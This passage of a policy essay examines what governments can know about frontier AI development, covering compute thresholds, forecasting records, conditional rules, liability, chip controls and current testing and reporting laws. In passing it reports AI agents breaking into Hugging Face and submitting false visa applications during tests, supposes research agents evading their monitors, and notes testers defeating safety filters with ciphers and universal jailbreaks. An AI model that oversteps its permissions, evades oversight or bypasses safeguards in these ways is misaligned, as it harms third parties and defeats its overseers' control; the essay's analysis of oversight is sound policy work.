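Epoch concludes that GPT-5 was probably trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor, although the exact figures are uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for pre-training if OpenAI had continued the trend. Epoch attributes the drop to pressure from competitors and says that applying the new methods to a larger model would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total computing costs for research probably rose.

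Other developers also limited the size of their training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's computing power. The industry's largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so most of these leading models probably fell below California's threshold. Epoch expected training runs to start growing again, because developers could not keep scaling up post-training alone for much more than a year.

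Both thresholds also leave out the computing power a model uses to answer questions after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that would require 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. A developer could then stay far below either threshold and offer the same ability at a higher cost per answer.

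The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, to which it later added a reasoning stage, with less computing power than the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula above comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computing power. He also said that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold. The threshold can therefore miss some strong models while covering many weaker ones.

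Inside knowledge might have led to a better rule. Erben and colleagues write that their own advice would probably have been different a year earlier. Of the companies building reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods, so the researchers relied partly on informal conversations with company employees. But the EU's negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, and even OpenAI, which knew its own research best, seems to have misjudged what was coming. Epoch thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's largest training run so far, and GPT-5 surpassed it within six months.

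### What the thresholds still do well

Erben and colleagues nevertheless consider training compute the best available indicator of a model's capabilities before release. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider could check it without seeing trade secrets. Because large training runs are expensive, a threshold also spares universities and small companies. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. Officials would then know which companies to question, and could ask about things other than computing power. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, so a strong small model can still come under the rules if officials learn about it.

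Policymakers may not learn about a relevant training run from its developer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical means of checking that developers report their computing power accurately and disclose every relevant training run.

The EU has also been slow to correct the number. The Commission can change it without new legislation, but the Act sets no formula for doing so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still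 not committed to a revision by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. *Beyond Training* listed the threshold as unchanged in September 2026. Outsiders had identified the problem more than a year earlier, so ignorance of frontier research does not explain the delay. One reason to change the threshold rarely is that companies need to know which rules will apply to them.

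### Forecasts with a date and an outcome

Forecasts that give dates test foresight more directly than rules do, because rules can fail for political reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects predictions from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, contains dated predictions that its authors later graded. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts. The table compares some forecasts from these three sources with statements by OpenAI and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

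| Source | Forecast, target or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| FRI expert panel | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems: 14% (median expert) | GPT-5.2 scored 33% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, in mid-2025: 85% | About 75% |
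| Metaculus, late 2024 | First general AI system: around 2031 (median) | Open; the median had moved to October 2032 by July 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Over 80% of Anthropic's own approved code in May 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | Reached in September 2026, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Amodei, on capacity for 2026 | Tenfold growth in a year | Revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter |

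FRI's participants were too cautious on both questions. The experts came closer than the superforecasters on the Olympiad, but both groups thought the result very unlikely. FRI has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a development predicted to take twelve months would take about eighteen. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on track, but these are harder to check, and they were grading their own work. They are also not complete outsiders, since one of them, Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

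The later date on Metaculus shows that forecasters changed their minds, and it is too early to call either date wrong. The change may have little to do with automated AI R&D. The question requires, among other things, a system that can control a robot to assemble a model car from written instructions. Slow progress in robotics could therefore push the date back even while AI takes over most of the research at a frontier developer.

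An official who relied on FRI's experts would have prepared too late for AI's advances in mathematics and programming, and one who relied on *AI 2027* would have prepared too early. How much either mistake matters depends on the decision. Hiring a team of testers a year too soon does little harm, but restricting AI development that early could do a lot.

### How the insiders did

OpenAI's research intern looks like the insiders' clearest success, but OpenAI set the target, built the system and decided whether it qualified. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A company can also meet a target by moving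 staff and chips to the project, which an outside forecaster can't do. The result is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can plan its own work than that it can foresee how AI will develop.

Amodei's prediction about code was a real forecast, but he expected the change too soon. He was speaking about code in general, but even at Anthropic, where adoption was probably faster than almost anywhere else, AI's share of code was still below 90% fourteen months later, by the company's own count. He was right about the direction, and an official who took the prediction seriously would have been better prepared than one who dismissed it.

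Amodei underestimated growth. The gap between 10-fold and 80-fold is less extreme than it looks, because the 80-fold figure assumes that one quarter's growth continues all year. Revenue roughly tripled in that quarter, whereas tenfold annual growth would mean a quarterly rise of about 78%. The plan may also have been deliberately cautious, since a company that buys too much computing power still has to pay for it. Even so, Anthropic was surprised by how much customers would use its coming models, although it knew what those models could do.

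Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that AI agents developed more slowly than he expected. He was comparing events with a general impression, so nobody can measure how far off he was. But he and Amodei were both close to frontier research, and they were surprised in opposite directions.

Public statements are an imperfect guide to what insiders know. Executives speak to investors, customers and recruits, and may say something different from what their researchers expect. Developers also make narrower predictions that they seldom publish, such as how well a large training run will perform based on the results of smaller ones. Those predictions may be much more accurate than the ones in the table. If so, access to them could help a government more than insiders' public record suggests.

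### A forecast from inside government

Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, did not work at an AI company at the time, though he was not an ordinary outsider. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he said that little about AI's development had surprised him. He had expected models with alarming hacking abilities in late 2025 or early 2026, and says he predicted much of this publicly. If he is right, an official could foresee the main technical developments without working at a frontier developer. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

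The claim is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, because Ball was looking back and chose which predictions to mention. He also named exceptions. He had not expected coding agents to become so popular, and a sudden improvement in models that simulate the physical world led him to expect dexterous robots sooner. He had wrongly predicted that DeepSeek would stop releasing its best model openly by the end of March 2026. The popularity of coding agents and DeepSeek's releases depended on what people chose to do, which technical knowledge alone could not have predicted.

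Ball also recalled that Washington as a whole did not share his expectations when he wrote the plan. He drafted it partly for officials who would reread it later, once they took advanced AI more seriously. A government can thus employ someone who anticipates AI progress and still be unprepared because its decision-makers do not believe the forecast.

### A fair comparison

None of these records shows whether insiders forecast better than outsiders, because the two groups answered different questions at different times. The closest comparison comes from FRI's expert panel, which includes people from industry as well as academics and policy specialists. FRI's early results showed no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts. But the panelists from industry may not have seen a frontier developer's unreleased models, and similar forecasts may be equally wrong.

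A proper test would put the same questions, on the same day, to researchers who work on unreleased models and to outside experts and officials. Everyone would give probabilities, and a third party would judge the outcomes. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84 and one of 2.3% scores 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The test would need dozens of questions, since one proves little, and would have to exclude events that a company controls, such as its own release dates.

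The test should also vary how far ahead people forecast. Insiders should do well over three to six months, because the next model may already exist inside the company. Their advantage may shrink over two years, when everyone has to guess which methods will work. Inside knowledge would then help little with a law that takes three years to pass, although it could help a lot with an emergency measure.

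Insiders may be better forecasters, or more familiar with the technology, so a difference between the groups would not prove that access caused it. To measure the value of access, the organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the outside experts a confidential briefing on a company's latest results. If the briefed group forecast better, the briefing would be the likely reason. The companies would have to agree, and the participants would have to keep their forecasts secret until the information became public.

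Questions about capabilities and questions about consequences would need separate scores. Ball said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that when the iPhone appeared in 2007, it was easy to predict that everyone would carry a web browser, but very difficult to predict Uber or the effects of social media. Apple's engineers knew more about the phone than anyone outside the company, but they could not have worked out from its design how it would affect taxi drivers and voters. For AI, a capability question might be whether a model will complete a week-long research project without help by a certain date, and a consequence question might be whether companies will hire fewer junior researchers the year after. If briefed experts did better only on capability questions, governments would have good reason to seek early access to test results, but they would still have to look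 for signs of harm among the employers, hospitals and banks that use the technology.

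## Can rules be written that need less inside knowledge?

If neither officials nor company executives can reliably predict how AI will develop, one response is to write rules that don't depend on predictions. The argument is that a detailed standard works only if the people who wrote it foresaw the systems and methods it would apply to, so rules should depend on something else, such as a measured event, harm that has already happened, or a physical input like chips.

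All three steps concern knowledge of the future, while inside knowledge is mostly about the present, such as what a company's newest model can do. A rule can therefore require less knowledge of the future but more inside knowledge.

### Ball's argument against detailed standards

Dean Ball made this argument in February 2026, before he joined OpenAI, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He observed that the US had no safety standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for frontier developers and no testing requirements for AI systems built by other AI systems. But he opposed creating them at the time, because he doubted that officials could design standards that improved on what companies already did and thought trying would probably make safety worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change which standards were possible and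 which were desirable. He concluded that the best available option was to trust the companies with the details, provided someone checked on them.

This conclusion only partly follows. Ball's doubts are about standards that officials design themselves, but a government can also require other developers to adopt a practice that the most careful one already follows. That takes little foresight, although officials have to know what the most careful developer does. Ball's comparison with accounting suggests another way. Specialists at a private non-profit write the US accounting standards, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the non-profit and gives its standards legal force.

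Relying on company practice also assumes that companies will take the precautions they know are right. Winter and Bullock accept that a consortium of AI companies might write better safety standards than a government could. But they point out that the consortium could not force a company to comply when billions of dollars were at stake, and that for-profit companies put their shareholders first.

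Ball recognises part of this problem. Under the Californian and New York laws, nobody verifies that developers follow their published safety plans, which he compares to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without an auditor. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's law, and no trusted institution existed to decide whether it had. Ball wants private bodies to do the checking. They would have to see a company's practice to compare it with its plan, so his alternative gives inside access to them instead of government officials.

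### Rules that wait for a trigger

A conditional rule, often called an if-then rule, takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require government approval for internal use of new models once any model has completed a month-long research project without help. Legislators would not have to predict when that will happen, but they would still have to choose an event that indicates what they think it does.

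SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how a cost threshold can exclude a capable model. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. According to Winter and Bullock, the final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. They recommend letting an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update the definition faster than a legislature can.

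A rule's condition can also be a description instead of a number. Under the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill based companies' obligations on what their systems can do. Such descriptions go out of date more slowly than a dollar figure, but officials have to show that the condition holds, possibly in court, and much of the evidence would come from the company's own tests and logs.

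Bodkin and colleagues mention another approach, a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model for AI R&D. This rule would require no forecast and no measurement of capabilities against a threshold. But officials would need to know when the company finished the model and when its researchers began using it, and outsiders can rarely observe either date.

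### Building powers before rules

Winter and Bullock's strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to prepare governments to regulate before anyone decides what to require. It rests on four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Its capabilities, its risks and the best response to them are all deeply uncertain.
- A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
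- Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years.

If all four hold, a government that waits for certainty will have to act before it can act competently. Winter and Bullock recommend mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security against theft, and hiring many more technical experts. They think almost any realistic spending on these measures is justified, even with a 95% chance that it achieves nothing. The burden on companies would be small. The Biden administration proposed, but never finalised, a reporting rule that would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

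This strategy needs less prediction than a threshold does, but it does not reduce the need for inside knowledge. One of its top priorities is to start collecting company information now, so that officials know how to handle it before a decision depends on it.

A government might misuse its new powers. Winter and Bullock reply that measures such as reporting duties and hiring reforms are not easily abused. Clark, whose company, Anthropic, would be subject to those powers, endorses their recommendations in *Import AI 456*. But he is less reassured about misuse, because a determined government can turn a power into something more forceful than its drafters imagined.

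Winter and Bullock share some of this concern. They decline to recommend broader emergency powers, partly because they think the US government has abused existing ones in a contract dispute with Anthropic. Yet they acknowledge that the executive would need to act quickly in the classic catastrophic scenarios. A government that followed their advice might recognise an emergency early but lack the legal power to stop it.

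### Liability and insurance

Legislators need even less foresight to write liability rules. A court decides after a harm occurs who caused it and what they owe, and the prospect of paying encourages companies to take precautions that no official thought of. Winter and Bullock expect companies to take too few precautions without liability, and doubt that existing law sets the right incentives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. One such action might be an agent breaking into another company's systems during a test.

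The victim of such an attack would have to show which agent was responsible, and the best evidence would probably be in the developer's logs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor identify uncertainty about causation and the risk of discouraging useful development as two of the main limitations of liability. A court can order a company to hand over records, which may give the victim access that a regulator lacks. But that access comes after the damage and covers only one case.

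With insurance, some of the checking could happen before any harm occurs. Ball suggests that an insurer might cover a developer's legal liability only if the developer passes independent verification. (He discloses a small stake in a start-up that works on AI insurance.) An insurer would have a financial reason to examine the developer closely, but it would struggle to set a premium. Car insurers rely on records of past accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no comparable record, and that estimates of its probability therefore often differ by orders of magnitude. Insurers might respond by excluding the largest risks, or by demanding more access than the developer gives the government.

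### Reports from employees

Whistleblower protection helps when officials don't know what to ask. Winter and Bullock explain that California protects employees who report violations of the law, and that SB 53 adds protection for disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only for staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing those risks. An engineer on another team who noticed research agents evading their monitors might have no protection if the company had broken no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety even if no law had been broken.

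This method depends on employees understanding the work around them, and automation may reduce that understanding. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and they no longer know what they have been doing. Stronger legal protection would not help employees report a problem that none of them had noticed.

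### Controls on chips and data centres

Governments can track chips without understanding AI research. US export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips. IFP credits the controls with giving the US about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months in model capabilities.

Enforcing these controls takes inside knowledge about customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he was unaware of any diversion. If the allegations and his account are both correct, even Nvidia did not know where its chips had gone.

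Using hardware controls to limit automated AI R&D would be harder, because the same chips can serve customers or do research. IFP describes meters that could be used to infer from a data centre's power use whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Training typically uses more power and produces large, coordinated peaks. It is unclear whether the meters would work if an operator disguised its activity. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how AI chips are used. Detecting training would also miss some automated research. When an AI agent writes research code, the data centre is running a finished model, just as it does when a customer uses a chatbot, so a power meter might not distinguish the two.

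### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject policies based on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because they think those estimates have no sound basis. They prefer measures that remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, incident reporting, more technical expertise in government, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws.

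They also recommend, more cautiously, making AI widely available, including through models that anyone can download. This would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI starts to develop differently. They don't specify what should trigger that shift, and someone would still have to notice that AI's development had changed.

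Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When malicious software began to spread over the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, developers improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, and paid people who reported flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers. The pair suggest doing similar work now for schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming so far, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

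Most of the knowledge needed for this lies outside AI companies. To protect hospitals, a government has to know which of them run outdated software, which it can't learn from a developer's research plans. Early access to models still helps the people who maintain the defences. IFP notes that they can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have anything comparable. People who write rules and people who repair software therefore need different kinds of access.

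### The Institute for Progress's plan for pacing

IFP combines several of these ideas. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP considers "pacing" vague and proposes to define it as a conditional policy, based on thresholds it wants CAISI to work out in advance. After crossing a threshold, a company could shift staff and computing power from risky automated research to serving customers and building new applications, or to work on AI safety and society's defences.

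Under this plan, the chips would keep running. IFP says leading companies use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, so they could shift a lot of it to customers. If a company used 60% of its chips for development and 40% for customers, moving a third of the development chips would increase its capacity for customers by half. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today.

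IFP proposes five criteria for any preparatory measure. It should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks of automated AI R&D prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

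Requiring that rules impose little burden even if the risks prove unlikely is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" test, so people who disagree about an intelligence explosion could support many of the same measures. Rules that target only dangerous development require much more inside knowledge, because officials have to distinguish it from harmless work at the same company. It is also hard to protect cautious companies if a threshold depends on each company's own measurements. A developer that tests its internal models thoroughly could find that it has crossed the threshold, while a careless rival with an equally capable model reports nothing.

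### Who would know that a company had crossed a threshold?

IFP offers possible thresholds only as illustrations. The table considers who would probably find out first in each case.

| Illustrative threshold | Who would probably know first | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve faster than a set rate | The developer, from tests of internal models | The rate for released models, some time later |
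| An AI system finds an efficient attack on widely used encryption | The developer, or whoever was using the system | Whether the attack works, once experts see the method |
| Someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon below a set cost | The people who made it | Very little before an attack, unless they are discovered |
| Misaligned AI systems cause more than a set amount of harm | The developer, or the victims if the harm spreads | The damage outside the company |

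Company disclosures have already prompted government action on encryption. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. But companies are not always required to disclose what they know. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

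The rate of improvement is the threshold most directly related to automated AI R&D. Suppose the limit is twice the previous year's rate, and in May a developer finishes a model whose improvement exceeds it. The developer immediately starts using the model for research and releases it in August. An outside index would record the jump in August, after the developer had used the model for three months to help build its successor. To find out in May, officials would need the internal test results, some assurance that the company ran the tests properly, and confirmation that it had reported its best model.

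The main objection to conditional rules is that they don't remove the need for access. IFP itself wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act would also combine conditional rules with access. Under the draft, CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, and government evaluators would work inside the companies. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

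However, officials would need only a few facts at the right time to apply a trigger, not a general view of a company's research. These might include internal test scores, the date internal use began, and how the company divides its computing power. Mandatory reports could supply these facts if someone checked the reports. Choosing the threshold takes a deeper understanding of the research, which officials would need again whenever the methods changed.

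### When harm is fast or irreversible

Supporters of liability and resilience can reply that their approaches don't need a trigger, so nobody has to measure progress inside a company. This is a good answer for many harms. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or helps a criminal steal money, the victim may be able to sue, and banks and software companies can improve their defences before the next attack.

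Liability works less well when the damage is greater than the company can pay. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a $3 billion safeguard might remove that risk. The safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. But the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so the safeguard would save it only $1 billion in expected losses, and it would have no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance would solve this only if insurers could cover the full trillion dollars, and even then no payment could compensate people who had died.

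Resilience takes time to build. IFP describes Anthropic's Mythos model as a significant jump in hacking ability, and in IFP's most worrying scenarios such jumps happen every week or even every day. Defenders who need four months to deal with each jump can keep up with one every six months, but if a jump comes every month, they will have dealt with only three of the twelve by the end of the year. Better AI would help defenders work faster too, especially on software, but biological defences are harder to speed up. According to IFP, attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, whereas defenders need factories, medicines and equipment.

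Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that restricting access to advanced AI systems might help in the short run. But they expect this to gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind. That may be too little time for a hospital to replace its computer systems, but enough to fix their most dangerous flaws. Defenders can use that time only if someone tells them what the new model can do before attackers get a similar one.

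## What can governments see inside AI companies today?

Governments now examine some frontier models before public release, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies, as in the US and Britain. The EU and California can demand information by law, and New York will be able to from January 2027, but the companies write most of what officials receive. The table shows the main arrangements as of December 2026.

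| Arrangement | What officials receive | When | Binding? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five US developers | Models to test, some with reduced safeguards | Before release | No | Only if a company submits an internal model |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models to test, mainly for hacking ability | During a 30-day review | No | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments; incident reports | Every quarter; within 15 days of an incident | Yes | Yes, in summary |
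| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus a registration statement | Every quarter; within 72 hours of an incident | From January 2027 | Yes, in summary |
| EU AI Act | Company reports, answers to requests, access to models | When a model reaches the market, after serious incidents, and on request | Yes | Disputed |
| UK AISI's agreements | Models and some safeguards to test | Before release | No | Only if a company submits an internal model |

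### Testing by the US government

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers. The agreements let it test models before release, including versions with reduced safeguards, and do some of this testing in classified settings. Classified testing is useful because only people who know how a nuclear weapon works can tell whether a model's answer about one is right, but outside researchers can't check the results.

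CAISI and UK AISI have also tested companies' safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filters missed requests hidden in ciphers, and that the testers also found "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used the findings to strengthen their filters. This access is useful, but it concerns what customers might do with a model, and a company's own researchers may be using a version without these filters.

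A company also decides when to submit a model. Pistillo cites a METR report from spring 2026, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If a company used a model internally for two months and gave government testers access for the last 30 days, its researchers would have had the model for about a month before the testers did.

The 30-day review comes from Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, an executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. But the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without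 the text, outsiders can't tell which models the review covers or whether a company can start using a model internally before the review begins.

CAISI may also have too few people to use its access. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has since also been its acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

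### Incident reports to the White House

On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first demand for information came after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The task force said that notifying the government of such incidents was "not optional". But its statement named no penalty for reporting late, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report.

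A week later, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027 and may go further than incident reports. Scott Kupor, the vice chair, said the task force was looking at ways for the government to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

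The visa applications show why verification matters. RMF24 reports that Anthropic detected the incidents in late September, when the earliest could have been about four months old. Even if the company had been required to report incidents immediately, officials would not have learned of them any sooner, because the company did not know about them.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. Their provisions on internal use are nearly identical. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must send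 the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively", according to Kwon and Casper's analysis of both laws as they stood in January 2026. A company could measure it by the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs, or how far the company relies on its work. If 20 engineers used a new model to write training code for six weeks, one company might call that an experiment, while another might consider it extensive use and review its risk assessments beforehand.

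California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. The laws don't cover every incident, and in IFP's reading they did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

New York also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. Officials therefore learn which companies the law covers, but not which systems those companies run internally. California has no such register, so its officials have to identify the companies themselves.

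State officials can pass reports to other parts of government, and California's law specifically mentions federal agencies. The quarterly summaries could therefore give CAISI information about internal use that its testing agreements don't provide, though only as the companies themselves report it.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had stronger powers than CAISI or UK AISI. Under the AI Act, it can order a developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and other information. If these don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual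 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also receives regular reports from companies that have signed the EU's code of practice. When a signatory puts one of its most capable models on the market, it must report, among other things, how the model has been used to develop other models. Pistillo notes that the company must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. On paper, these reports come closer to covering what a government needs to know about automated AI R&D than anything the American testing agreements provide.

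The Commission receives much less information about a model that stays inside the company. According to Kwon and Casper, it mainly gets the company's safety framework, which the code defines as a "high-level description" of procedures. The company must also report serious incidents, even if it never releases the model. Officials would then know the company's policy and any serious incidents, but not what the model can do.

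### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The reach of the Commission's powers depends partly on a dispute about two phrases in the Act. The Act applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", but it applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. A model is the trained network, and a system combines a model with tools and permissions that let it act.

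The argument that the Act covers internal use runs as follows:

1. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union".
2. A model needs access to code, data and computing power to do research, so a company's research agent is a system.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
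4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to the model inside the agent.

Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to cover a company's use of its own model, although the Commission's guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of market placement.

The same recital also gives companies their best counterargument. It exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say that its research agent saves time but isn't essential, because people could do the work. That becomes less believable as AI takes over more of the research, and a company whose models write most of its code would struggle to argue that its next product does not depend on them.

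Companies might also rely on the Act's exemption for AI that serves only "scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, since the Act treats product-oriented research differently. To separate the two, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which counts work as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception in the laboratory, but not an agent that improves the company's next commercial model. The analogy is sensible, but courts do not have to adopt it.

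Where a company uses an agent may matter as much as these definitions. The main argument that the Act applies depends on use in the EU, and a company could restrict an agent to its American offices. Another provision covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it, and it might apply if American researchers sent the agent's results to colleagues in Paris. A company that kept both the agent and its results in the United States would have a good case that the Act did not apply until the company released something in Europe.

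### Britain and the dispute over Claude Mythos

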